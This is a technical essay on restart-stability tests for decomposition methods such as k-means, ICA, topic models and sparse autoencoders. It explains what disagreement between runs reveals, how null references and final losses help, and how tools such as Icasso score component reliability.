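# Disagreement Between Optimizer Restarts as a Test of Whether a Decomposition Method Applies

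## What a restart test compares and what disagreement can mean

Decomposition methods are unsupervised methods that express data in terms of a set of learned parts. Researchers use them on unlabelled data to sort measurements into groups, separate brain signals that reach a scalp electrode as a mixture, find the subjects in a collection of texts, or break up the internal activity of a neural network. Depending on the field, the parts are called clusters, independent components, topics, or features, and "component" here means any of them.

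Most of these methods start from a random guess and improve it step by step, so a second run on the same data can end with different components. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes topics that appear in one run and vanish in the next, and documents that change topic between runs. A single run would not reveal this instability. A restart test repeats the fit, changing only the random starting point, and measures how similar the results are. The question is what this similarity reveals about whether the method applies, meaning whether the data have the kind of structure it assumes, so that its components describe parts of the data rather than accidents of the fitting procedure.

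### Four methods and what they assume

K-means clustering divides data points into K groups, where the user picks K. Each group has a center, and the method looks for the centers that minimize the average squared distance from a point to its nearest center:

$$Q(c_1,\dots,c_K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert X_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes k-means as an algorithm that assigns every point to the closest center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The algorithm assumes that the data fall into K compact groups but does not test this. Given points spread evenly over a square, it still returns K clusters.

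Independent component analysis (ICA) models measurements as weighted sums of hidden sources, x = As, where x holds the measurements, s the sources and A the unknown weights. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) lists three conditions that make the model identifiable: the sources are statistically independent, their distributions are not Gaussian, and A is square and invertible. Under these conditions, the data determine A and s except for the order, sign and scale of the sources.

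Topic models describe documents as mixtures of themes. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known one, in which a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. In this model, each document begins with a random set of topic proportions. Each word is generated by drawing a topic from those proportions and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics from the words. The model assumes that word order carries no information and that the analyst knows the number of topics. In a footnote, the paper disclaims any "epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

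A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, the vectors of numbers that a language model, for example, computes at a given layer for each fragment of text. An encoder turns the activation h into a long code z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,

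$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The columns of the decoder matrix are the SAE's dictionary, and each is the direction of one feature. The function σ keeps the code non-negative and mostly zero. In a plain SAE, σ sets negative values to zero, and the penalty term is the sum of the code's entries. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and needs no such penalty. In both cases, the assumption is that each activation is close to a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set.

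### Why two runs differ, and which differences to ignore

Fitting any of these models means lowering a loss or, equivalently, raising a likelihood. These losses are non-convex and have many local optima. An optimizer that only moves downhill ends at one of them, depending on where it started. That optimum may not be the lowest. If the loss were convex, every downhill path would lead to the same lowest value.

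The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In neural network training it may govern the initial weights, the order of the data, or both, so a study has to state which it varies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave every SAE the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues in their study. A shared seed can produce agreement on its own. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier report of good matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers depended on this shared seed.

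Some differences between runs don't count as disagreement. Reordering an SAE's latents shuffles the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way, but the SAE still computes exactly the same function. Doubling a direction and halving its coefficient also leaves the sum unchanged, though SAE training usually prevents this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one.

Whether a comparison should ignore sign depends on the method. It should in ICA, because flipping the signs of a source and its column of weights together leaves their product unchanged. In a standard SAE, coefficients cannot be negative, so a direction and its opposite are different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain both. Its definition of identifiability allows sign flips, which suits the paper's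 SAE variant because that variant permits negative coefficients. The same definition would count opposite features in a standard SAE as a match.

### The steps of the test

1. Fix the data and every setting, including the number of components, and decide exactly what the seed will vary.
2. Run the fit several times, keeping the final loss of each run along with its components. Two runs allow one comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs in their main experiment, enough to estimate a recurrence rate for each feature: the share of the other 95 runs that contain a match for it.
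3. Match the components. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues took each feature's nearest neighbour in the other run, so that two features may share a partner, and found that the two rules picked out almost the same set of matched features.
4. Score the agreement. For directions the usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular; both SAE studies counted 0.7 or more as a match. For two clusterings of the same points, von Luxburg favours the minimal matching distance, the share of points whose labels still differ after the best possible relabelling.
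5. Compare the score with a null reference, the agreement to expect when there is no shared structure to find.
6. Decide whether to interpret the components, keep only some of them, change the fit, or give up the method for these data.

A raw disagreement score means little without a null reference, which analysts can easily skip. Von Luxburg shows that disagreement between k-means solutions rises with K even on data with no clusters, so picking the K with the least disagreement favors small values. One remedy is to scramble each dimension of the data separately, repeat the procedure, and divide the real score by the score from the scrambled data.

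The null also has to be hard enough to beat. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations, and tested whether the features followed physical quantities such as a shock front. Shuffling a quantity across the grid was useless as a null, because it destroyed smoothness and every smooth pattern then passed easily. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as nulls. It measured alignment with physics rather than agreement between runs, but a restart test with too weak a null would also be too easy to pass.

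### Three causes of disagreement

If the runs disagree by more than the reference allows for, the optimizer may have stopped at poor solutions (poor optima), several different solutions may fit the data equally well (ties), or the data may lack the structure that the method assumes (missing structure). These explanations call for quite different responses.

Poor optima are common in text clustering. *Inference and Evaluation of the Multinomial Mixture Model for Text Clustering* compared fits from random starting points with a fit that started from the known categories of a set of Reuters news stories. The random starts predicted the documents' words much worse, and their results varied from run to run. The paper attributes this to the fitting algorithm getting stuck in the many local maxima of a high-dimensional likelihood.

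In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) produced the same situation with SAEs on synthetic data. They built vectors of 768 numbers as sums of about 60 directions from a known dictionary, so the sparse-sum assumption held exactly. With 3,072 true directions, all equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered the dictionary well (average cosine similarity 0.98) and explained 81% of the variance in the data. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18 and the explained variance to 40%. Their own method, which solves for each example's coefficients separately instead of using an encoder, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. The SAE's weak encoder explains some of its shortfall, but at the larger size, re-solving the coefficients with the SAE's dictionary held fixed barely helped because the dictionary itself was wrong.

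Ties can arise even when the model is correct. ICA with Gaussian sources gives the cleanest proof, which *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* rehearses. Let the sources s be independent Gaussians with unit variance, and let Q be any rotation. Define new sources s′ = Qs and new weights A′ = AQᵀ. Then

$$A's'=AQ^{\mathsf T}Qs=As=x$$

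and s′ is again a set of independent Gaussians with unit variance. The data really are a linear mixture of independent sources, yet infinitely many mixtures account for them equally well. This is why ICA requires non-Gaussian sources.

SAEs can also have several solutions that fit about equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two true features that always occur together. Gerasimov and colleagues built a less extreme case with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, 20 lay in a single plane, and every data point was a plain sum of eight features. The generic features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the data fitted the SAE's assumption perfectly. In a plane, many different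 sets of directions can produce much the same sums.

The codes can also be ambiguous when the dictionary is fixed. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on a non-negligible share of inputs. The theorem does not show that every trained SAE has such a dictionary.

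The effect of missing structure is easiest to see when the experimenter has deliberately removed the structure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of a GPT-2 language model with random, untrained weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same as for the trained model. The set of stable features, which recur in nearly every run, was large for the trained model and collapsed for the random one across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic text explanations of the random model's features could still score well, so plausible explanations would not have revealed the problem. An untrained network has none of the structure that training creates, but it is an imperfect control because its activations still depend on the input text.

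### What the final losses add

The final losses help distinguish poor optima from the other two causes. If three of ten runs end at a loss of 0.10 and the other seven end between 0.13 and 0.20, the analyst can set the seven aside and recompute agreement among the three. If the three agree, the disagreement came from bad stopping points, and more restarts or a better optimizer should remove it. If the three still disagree, different solutions fit equally well, and further optimization to the same loss will not narrow them down to one.

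Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement among their SAEs to the non-convex loss and its many local optima. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because local optima can have equal or unequal losses, and finding out which is the case requires comparing the losses of the trained SAEs.

Runs with equal losses may all be stuck at about the same poor level, as can happen with the larger dictionaries of Choi and colleagues. Guarding against this requires a different optimizer or synthetic data with known components. The loss is also an average, so a component active on one data point in a thousand barely changes it. Two runs with nearly equal losses may therefore still differ in how well they captured rare components.

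The losses also don't distinguish ties from missing structure, because many solutions also reach the same loss when the data favour no particular decomposition. Telling the two apart requires comparing the runs with the null reference and checking what they share. In the synthetic experiment with the crowded plane, the runs disagreed about individual directions but overlapped on the plane more than expected by chance.

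### Restarts, resampling and retraining

Other ways of repeating an analysis resemble a restart but test different things. Hyvärinen distinguishes computational reliability, which is checked by running the algorithm from many starting points, from statistical reliability, which is checked by changing the data, for instance by bootstrapping (drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement). An optimizer that always reached a single global optimum would pass every restart test but could still return different components on a new sample if the samples were small. Most of the clustering literature that von Luxburg reviews defines stability by resampling, so applying its results to restarts requires a separate argument.

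Changing the number of components is a different test from restarting with the same number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports both for SAEs of three sizes. Between seeds at the same size, 91.8% of features matched in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The shares that had a match in all the larger dictionaries were 59.2%, 72.6% and 48.5%, respectively. The smallest dictionary was the most repeatable across seeds, but the middle one had the highest share of features with matches in all the larger dictionaries.

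SAEs are trained on data from a network that also had a random start. Patil and colleagues trained three networks for each of 12 equations and then three SAEs for each network. Only a comparison between SAEs of the same network is a restart test. Two separately trained networks may arrange the same information along different directions, so their SAEs could disagree even if each had decomposed its own network perfectly.

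### What follows from each result

Suppose the data have one true decomposition T, and two runs return A and B. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the minimal matching distance does,

$$d(A,B)\le d(A,T)+d(T,B)$$

If A and B lie far apart, at least one of them is at least half that distance from the truth. Nelson and colleagues make the same point about SAEs, that poor agreement between runs necessarily means poor recovery of any ground truth. Whatever its cause, disagreement is therefore evidence against treating one run's components as the unique parts of the data. The method may still be useful for those data, because a better optimizer may find what the first one missed, and runs may recover the same plane even when they find different directions within it.

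The inequality does not show that runs that agree are correct. A and B can coincide and both be far from T, or there may be no T. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, normally returns the same axes every time on any data, and k-means can be perfectly repeatable with the wrong number of clusters. Choi and colleagues did find that agreement between seeds closely tracked recovery of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90 across their synthetic settings. But all of those datasets were sparse sums by construction, so the correlation cannot show how often runs agree when there is no true dictionary to recover.

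## Clustering: why repeated k-means runs disagree

Most of the theory of clustering stability concerns k-means and grew out of the problem of choosing K, the number of clusters. A popular method is to try several values of K and keep the one whose results vary least. Research on this method is the closest thing to a worked-out theory of what disagreement between runs reveals, and it supports the method only under fairly narrow conditions.

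### The instability score

Von Luxburg defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the expected distance between the clusterings it produces from two independent samples of n points:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(C_K(S_n),\,C_K(S'_n)\big)\big]$$

Here C_K(S_n) is the clustering of the sample S_n into K clusters, and d is a distance between clusterings. An analyst usually has only one sample, so the usual protocol manufactures substitutes. For each K, the analyst makes b altered versions of the data, by subsampling or adding noise, clusters each version, and averages the distances between all pairs of results:

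$$\widehat{\mathrm{Instab}}(K,n)=\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}d(C_i,C_j)$$

The method chooses the K with the lowest average instability score, after correcting for the score's tendency to rise with K. The size of the alteration to the data matters because heavy noise or a tiny subsample can destroy the clusters, while a negligible change gives the same clustering every time and makes the stability meaningless.

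For d, the most convenient choice in theory is the minimal matching distance:

$$d_{MM}(C,C')=\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{C(X_i)\neq\pi(C'(X_i))\}$$

The minimum is over all relabellings π of the K clusters. K-means clusterings that cover different points are still easy to compare, because each can be extended to any new point by assigning it to the nearest center.

A restart test uses these formulas to compare runs from different random starts on the same data, rather than runs on altered data sets. Earlier theory had left out the variation caused by random starts. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2012) included it by taking the expectation over starting points as well as samples. With few runs, the average also needs a small correction because the double sum includes each run's distance to itself, which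 is zero. With ten runs, the uncorrected average is a tenth too low.

### Two groups and three centers

Suppose the data form two equal, well-separated groups on a line, and the analyst sets K = 3. Two centers end up sharing one group, which they cut in half, and the third center covers the other group. Half the runs split the left group and half split the right. For two runs that split different groups, the clusters overlap as follows, in shares of all points:

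| | Run B: whole left group | Run B: right group, first half | Run B: right group, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: left group, first half | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Run A: left group, second half | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Run A: whole right group | 0 | 25% | 25% |

A relabelling can pair each row with only one column. The best relabelling keeps a quarter of all points from the left group and a quarter from the right, so the runs agree on half the points and their distance is 0.5. Two runs picked at random split different groups half the time, so the expected instability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With K = 2, every run returns the two groups and the instability is 0, so choosing the K with the lowest instability gives the right K in this example.

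The figure of 0.25 holds when runs that split the same group cut it in the same place, as they do on a line. A round group in a plane can be cut equally well in any direction. If the direction is random, two runs that split the same group disagree, on average, on about a quarter of its points, or an eighth of all points, and the expected instability rises to about 0.31.

### An algorithm that never gets stuck

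The early theory studied an idealized k-means that always finds the global optimum. Ben-David and colleagues proved the central result, which von Luxburg presents in simplified form. As the sample grows, the instability goes to zero if the loss has a unique global minimum in the limit of infinite data, and stays above zero if it has several. Neither condition specifies whether K is correct.

If data form three equal groups, two close together and the third further off, then merging the close pair gives clearly the lowest loss at K = 2. Every large sample leads to that merger, so the result is perfectly stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the groups instead sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, three different mergers tie for the lowest loss. Two samples then lead to different mergers two thirds of the time, and different mergers disagree on a third of the points,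 so the instability is 2/9, or about 0.22. K is too small in both arrangements, and only the symmetry differs. Since real data are hardly ever perfectly symmetric, idealized k-means with enough data is stable at practically any K, an interpretation von Luxburg calls "distressing".

Shamir and Tishby rescued some information by asking how fast the instability vanishes. Multiplying it by √n stops it from shrinking to zero, and for a unique optimum the rescaled instability approaches

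$$\sum_{i<j}\int_{B_{ij}}\frac{V_{ij}}{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert}\,p(x)\,dx$$

where B_ij is the boundary between clusters i and j, p is the density of the data, the c's are the optimal centers, and V_ij describes how much the boundary fluctuates from sample to sample. The sum is large when boundaries run through crowded regions, because a slight shift then carries many points across. Too large a K forces a boundary through the middle of a real group, so it tends to score badly. Too small a K leaves the boundaries in the gaps between groups, and it scores about as well as the right K.

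High instability is therefore a sign that cluster boundaries lie in dense regions. Low instability is a weaker sign that they lie in sparse regions, because a clustering can be stable even when its boundaries cut through dense ones. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed such clusterings by making the centers vary along the boundary instead of across it. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and expects the rule to hold for most real data.

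A restart test would not detect any of this, because every restart uses the same data. Restarts of k-means disagree only because the algorithm misses the global optimum or because several clusterings tie exactly for it.

### Jittering and jumping

Von Luxburg distinguishes two effects. In "jittering", the boundaries of one solution shift slightly from sample to sample. In "jumping", the algorithm reaches a different optimum, mainly because of its random start, as in the two-group example with K = 3. When both the sample and the start vary, von Luxburg suspects that jumping contributes more to the disagreement, because two different optima usually lie further apart than two slightly shifted copies of one.

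Bubeck and colleagues explain why jumping can indicate that K is too large. In well-separated data, a center tends to stay in the group where it starts. If every group receives at least one starting center, the final clustering depends only on how many centers each group received. When K equals the number of groups, the only possible allocation is one center per group. When K is larger, the extra centers can go to different groups, and each allocation leads to a different clustering.

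They proved this for two Gaussian groups on a line, with unlimited data and the smaller group holding a fifth of the points. With two centers and groups 7 standard deviations apart, centers that start within 2.5 standard deviations of the two means remain that close. With three centers and groups 14.5 standard deviations apart, a run that starts with two centers in one group also ends with two centers there. The even split between the two outcomes comes from an assumed starting rule that puts the spare center in either group equally often. The theorem proves only that the algorithm does not undo that choice.

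This argument fails when K is too small, because some group has no center of its own and centers move between groups. Von Luxburg gives an example with K = 2 and three round groups of unit variance, centered at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). If the groups are equally large, k-means nearly always merges the top two and looks stable. Changing only the group sizes, so that the top right group holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, makes some runs merge the top two and others merge the left two.

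In the unequal case, the final loss (average squared distance) is about 17 when the top two groups are merged and about 21.5 when the left two are merged. The runs therefore disagree because some stop at a worse optimum, rather than because the two solutions are tied. If an analyst discards the runs with the higher loss, the remaining runs will agree perfectly on a clustering that still has too few clusters.

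With a good starting rule, the actual k-means algorithm should be stable at the right K, unstable above it, and either stable or unstable below it. This has been proved only in simple cases, and von Luxburg states the general version as a conjecture.

### Disagreement at the right K

The pattern depends on each group getting a center at the start, which the most obvious rule, starting from K randomly chosen data points, does not ensure. With K groups of equal size, the chance of choosing one point from each is K!/K^K, or 22% for three groups and 0.04% for ten. K-means can recover from some bad starts but not all, so its success rate is higher than these figures.

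Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, described the bad local optima in which k-means can get stuck. There are none for two equal, round Gaussian groups with two centers, but they exist with three or more groups, even when the groups are equally large and far apart. Their simplest example has three groups on a line, centered at −2, 0 and 2. If the points of each group are spread evenly over a distance of 0.3 on either side of its center, then k-means centers at −2.15, −1.85 and 1 form a local optimum. Two of these centers share the left group, and the third sits in the empty space between the other two groups.

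This solution disagrees with the correct one on half the points, the same distance of 0.5 as between the two solutions in the two-group example. The agreement score therefore cannot distinguish a K that is too large from a correct K with a bad run, but the losses can. The competing solutions in the two-group example fit equally well, whereas here the average squared distance is 0.03 for the correct solution and 0.69 for the bad one, about 23 times as large.

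Qian and colleagues then proved that, for well-separated groups, every local optimum has the same kind of structure. Several centers may share one group, one center may sit at the mean of several groups, and a center may be left with almost no points. Every other group has exactly one center, close to the group's true center. The proof requires extreme separation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of groups and reaches tens of thousands of group radii for three groups. The paper leaves open whether this much separation is necessary, and its own runs on four Gaussian groups in a plane ended in the predicted configurations at much more ordinary distances.

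A bad run is thus partly right, and an analyst can find signs of its errors without a second run. A center that covers several groups lies far from its own points, and centers that share a group lie close to each other. *A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022) uses these distances to identify faulty centers. In the example above, the center at 1 is on average 1 unit from its points, while the other two are 0.075 from theirs and 0.3 from each other. Restarts are better for detecting an error than for locating it, unless the analyst scores each cluster separately.

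Errors from a poor start are worse when clusters are well separated. Fränti and Sieranoja (2019), in *How much can k-means be improved by using better initialization and repeats?*, measured the share of wrong clusters on a benchmark of artificial data. Starting each center far from the others cut this share from 15% to 6% on average, and repeating the algorithm 100 times cut it to 1%. K-means could improve on a poor start where clusters overlapped, but where they were well separated the result depended entirely on the start, because centers could not move across the gaps. Runs that each use a single random start may therefore disagree badly on the data that k-means suits best.

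### How hard each run searches

Few people use single random starts. In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) describe the common routine, which is to run k-means many times with k-means++ initialization and keep the result with the lowest loss. K-means++ favours starting points far from those already chosen. Under this routine they seldom saw jumping, even when K was too large. When each run used a single random start, on three groups with K = 4, they found four different outcomes. Three split one of the groups in two, and the fourth split the left group into three.

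This matters when designing a restart test, because "one run" can mean a single start or the best of several. In the example of two groups with K = 3, one of the two splits will have a slightly lower loss in a finite sample. If each run is the best of 20 starts, it will miss that split only when all 20 starts reach the other one, which happens about once in a million runs. The measured instability drops from 0.25 to practically zero, though K is still wrong and the two solutions are still nearly equal. Better optimization has made the actual algorithm behave like the idealized one, so the test no longer detects that K is wrong.

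Disagreement between restarts is therefore a usable sign that K is too large only if each run searches well enough to put a center in every group, but not so well that all runs choose the same clustering among those with nearly equal loss. Recording the loss of every start, not just the lowest, avoids part of this problem because a very different clustering with almost the same loss then remains visible.

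Mourer and colleagues test stability by perturbing the data with noise, which shifts the cluster boundaries. This test can miss a K that is too small, so they also cluster the data within each cluster. If a cluster itself splits in a stable way, K was too small. Their score subtracts the stability found within clusters from the stability of the clustering as a whole.

On 73 artificial data sets, the best k-means version of this score found the true number of clusters 56 times. Two older stability scores, both based on resampling, found it 45 and 20 times, so the answer depends a great deal on how an analyst measures stability. An ordinary index built from distances within and between clusters found it 53 times, so stability has no large advantage over simpler measures here. The data sets were also chosen so that the algorithms could do well on them, and most of the seven real ones had to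 be preprocessed before the labelled classes formed clusters at all.

### Certifying that a clustering is nearly unique

Restarts can also miss a rival solution, whichever starting rule is used, so finding none does not rule one out. If 1% of starts lead to a very different clustering with an equally low loss, 100 restarts will miss it 37% of the time.

Meilă and Zhang (2021), in *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering*, bound how different any rival clustering could be instead of searching for rivals. Their method takes a clustering C that the analyst has already found, by k-means or otherwise, and aims to guarantee that every clustering into K clusters with a loss no higher than C's differs from C on at most a share ε of the points. They measure this difference with the minimal matching distance, under another name. The guarantee covers clusterings that no run has found,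 and it requires no assumption about how the data arose.

Checking all clusterings one by one is impossible, so the method relaxes the problem to one that a computer can solve. It represents C by an n × n matrix X(C), whose entry for points i and j is 1 divided by the size of their cluster if they share one, and 0 otherwise. In this form the k-means loss is proportional to ⟨D, X(C)⟩, where D holds the squared distances between points and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The matrices of all possible clusterings lie inside a larger convex set, and the method searches that set for the matrix least like X(C) among those with no higher loss:

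$$\kappa=\min_{X'}\,\langle X(C),X'\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle D,X'\rangle\le\langle D,X(C)\rangle$$

The overlap of X(C) with itself is K. If κ is close to K, even the most different candidate is nearly the same as C. The bound is

$$\varepsilon=(K-\kappa)\,p_{\max}$$

where p_max is the share of points in the largest cluster. It is valid only if ε is no larger than the share in the smallest cluster. If ε is also below 1/n, no other clustering can do as well, and C is the global optimum.

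Meila (2018) introduced the method in *How to tell when a clustering is (approximately) correct using convex relaxations* and tested it on four Gaussian groups in 15 dimensions. For 1,024 points whose groups were close enough to touch, every clustering at least as good as the one found differed from it on at most 1.44% of the points. For 2,118 simulated configurations of the aspirin molecule, which has two low-energy states, the corresponding bound for two clusters was 6.5% after 106 outliers were removed. This bound was informative because it was well below the smaller cluster's 26% share of the points.

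The method often fails to give a guarantee. When the groups were unequal in size and more spread out, the bound was at least 0.21, but the smallest group held only 0.1 of the points, so the bound guaranteed nothing. This failure does not prove that a different clustering with about the same loss exists, because the convex set also contains matrices that correspond to no clustering. Restarts are better for proving that one exists, since they only need to find a single example. Meilă and Zhang likewise use random perturbation to prove instability and the certificate to prove stability.

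The guarantee as defined so far covers only clusterings whose loss is no higher than C's, so a distant clustering with a very slightly higher loss does not count against it. Meilă and Zhang therefore define a second version with slack, which covers every clustering whose loss exceeds C's by no more than a chosen amount. For the two groups with K = 3, any slack larger than the tiny difference in loss between the two splits includes the other split. That split is at distance 0.5 and the smallest cluster holds only 0.25 of the points, so no valid certificate can exist. Twenty-start runs that always agreed would have suggested that no distant clustering was nearly as good.

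Even with slack, a certificate shows that the clustering is unique at a given K, but not that K is the number of groups. Nested groups can have certifiable clusterings at several levels, and Meilă and Zhang accept all of them as correct. On that view, merging the close pair among three groups legitimately describes the data at a coarser scale. Whether the merge is a mistake depends on what the analyst wanted the clusters for.

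### From ten clusters to thousands of components

Von Luxburg limits the k-means results to data where each group is compact enough for a center to represent it and the number of groups is small, on the order of 10 rather than 100. K-means can only cut a long or curved group into pieces, and stability is then weak evidence of the number of groups. With many clusters, a single badly placed boundary hardly affects the total, and starting rules become more likely to leave some group without a center. Qian and colleagues add that the number of possible bad configurations grows with the number of clusters, which makes it easier for a run to end in one.

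No theorem here covers dictionaries with thousands of components, such as those of SAEs, so what follows is inference. An SAE also differs from k-means because it describes each data point as a sum of several components instead of assigning it to one. But the counting problem is similar. If k-means restarts already go wrong with tens of clusters, we should expect some disagreement between dictionaries with thousands of components, even when the data suit the method and the dictionary is the right size. Such disagreement would not by itself show that the dictionary is too large. Agreement across the whole dictionary would be more surprising, and so more informative, if the runs started from different points.

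A single score for the whole solution also becomes less useful as the number of components grows. Suppose there are K equal clusters and a run makes one error of the kind described above, where one group has two centers and two other groups share one. The run then differs from the correct clustering on 1.5/K of the points, which is half the data for three clusters, 1.5% for 100 and 0.015% for 10,000. A large dictionary could contain dozens of such errors and still score above 99%, which is a reason to compute a recurrence rate for each component.

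Computing certificates at this scale is currently impractical. Meila's aspirin calculation took more than ten hours for about 2,000 points, or 42 minutes after discarding the 60% of points closest to their centers. The matrix has one entry for each pair of points, so a million activations would require a trillion entries. The method also assumes that each point belongs to exactly one cluster. Without a similar certificate for sparse sums, researchers can find rival dictionaries by restarting an SAE but cannot show that none exist.

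## Independent component analysis: clustering the components of many runs

ICA suits a restart test better than k-means does, because theory specifies when its components are unique and because researchers since the early 2000s have scored each component separately instead of giving the whole solution one score. All but one of the sources must be non-Gaussian. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) notes that a single Gaussian source does not make the mixing weights ambiguous.

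### Two Gaussian sources

Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data, which means transforming the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. With two sources, only one unknown then remains, an angle θ. If s₁ and s₂ are the true sources, also with unit variance, every candidate component has the form

$$y(\theta)=\cos\theta\,s_1+\sin\theta\,s_2$$

Mixing independent sources generally makes them look more Gaussian, so the algorithm searches for the angle at which y is least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavy tails. For independent sources,

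$$\mathrm{kurt}(y)=\cos^4\theta\;\mathrm{kurt}(s_1)+\sin^4\theta\;\mathrm{kurt}(s_2)$$

If both sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis of y is zero at every angle, which is the tie among rotations described earlier. If s₁ instead has a Laplace distribution, whose excess kurtosis is 3, and s₂ stays Gaussian, the curve becomes 3cos⁴θ, which peaks where y equals s₁ or its mirror image. An algorithm that climbs the curve recovers s₁ from every start except exactly 90°. Only one direction then remains for the Gaussian source, which is why the theory allows one Gaussian source. With a second Gaussian source in the mixture, every run still finds the Laplace source, but the other two components can point anywhere in the plane perpendicular to it.

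### Why restarts can agree about noise

We might expect restarts to disagree about the two Gaussian sources, since all angles are tied. But the tie is exact only with unlimited data. Suppose an algorithm maximizes the average of y₁⁴ + y₂⁴, where y₁ and y₂ are the two perpendicular components. If data point i lies at distance rᵢ and angle φᵢ from the origin, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^4\left[\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cos 4(\varphi_i-\theta)\right]$$

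This is a constant plus a sum of cosine waves with the same period, which is itself a single cosine wave. J therefore has one peak every 90°. Turning the axes by 90° only swaps the components and flips a sign, so every restart ends at the same solution. The angle of that solution reflects only chance irregularities in the sample, despite the perfect agreement, and would be different in a fresh sample.

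Restarts on fixed data test only the algorithm's reliability, so they miss this failure of statistical reliability. Hyvärinen asks whether an ICA algorithm could have produced a given component from pure noise, and here it could have done so in every restart. Bootstrapping would reveal the problem because the peak moves from one resampled dataset to the next. But it would understate the instability somewhat, because each resampled dataset shares some of the original's irregularities and its peak tends to fall near the original one.

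### Icasso

The standard software for this kind of test is Icasso, which Himberg and Hyvärinen built around the popular FastICA algorithm (*ICASSO*, 2003). They point out that real data never follow the ICA model exactly, so several different solutions may be equally good, in which case the components are not well defined. They also note that keeping only the best of many runs doesn't show how reliable any single component is. Icasso instead keeps the components from every run and works as follows.

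1. Run FastICA M times, using a new random starting point each time, a bootstrapped dataset each time, or both.
2. Pool the estimated components. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* gives the example of 50 runs with 15 components each, or 750 estimates.
3. Compute the similarity σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ| for every pair of estimates, where r is their correlation. The absolute value removes the arbitrary sign.
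4. Cluster the estimates hierarchically. Each estimate begins as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity. By default, it reports as many clusters as the data have dimensions.
5. Score each cluster and choose a representative, the "centrotype", which is the estimate with the greatest total similarity to the others in its cluster.

The score for a cluster C that holds n of the T pooled estimates is the quality index

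$$I_q(C)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in C}\sigma_{ij}-\frac{1}{n\,(T-n)}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{k\notin C}\sigma_{ik}$$

The first term is the average similarity within the cluster, and the second is the average similarity to components outside it. A component that appears in every run and is uncorrelated with all the others scores 1.

A cluster can have an index well above zero even when its direction is arbitrary. Suppose 20 runs extract 20 components each, and 18 of them are the same every time. The other two come from Gaussian sources, and each run places them at a random angle in their plane. If the clustering splits that plane evenly, each of the two clusters holds one estimate per run, spread over a 90° arc. The average similarity within a cluster is then about 0.82, partly because the formula counts each estimate's similarity to itself. The average similarity to estimates outside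 the cluster is only about 0.02, because nearly all the other components are uncorrelated with the plane, so the index is about 0.80. If the mixture contained only the two Gaussian sources, the index would be about 0.38, although the directions would be equally arbitrary.

*Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, a brain-imaging study that used Icasso, cites earlier work that counted components as reliable when the index exceeded 0.8. In a mixture of 20 components, two completely arbitrary directions would have an index of about 0.8.

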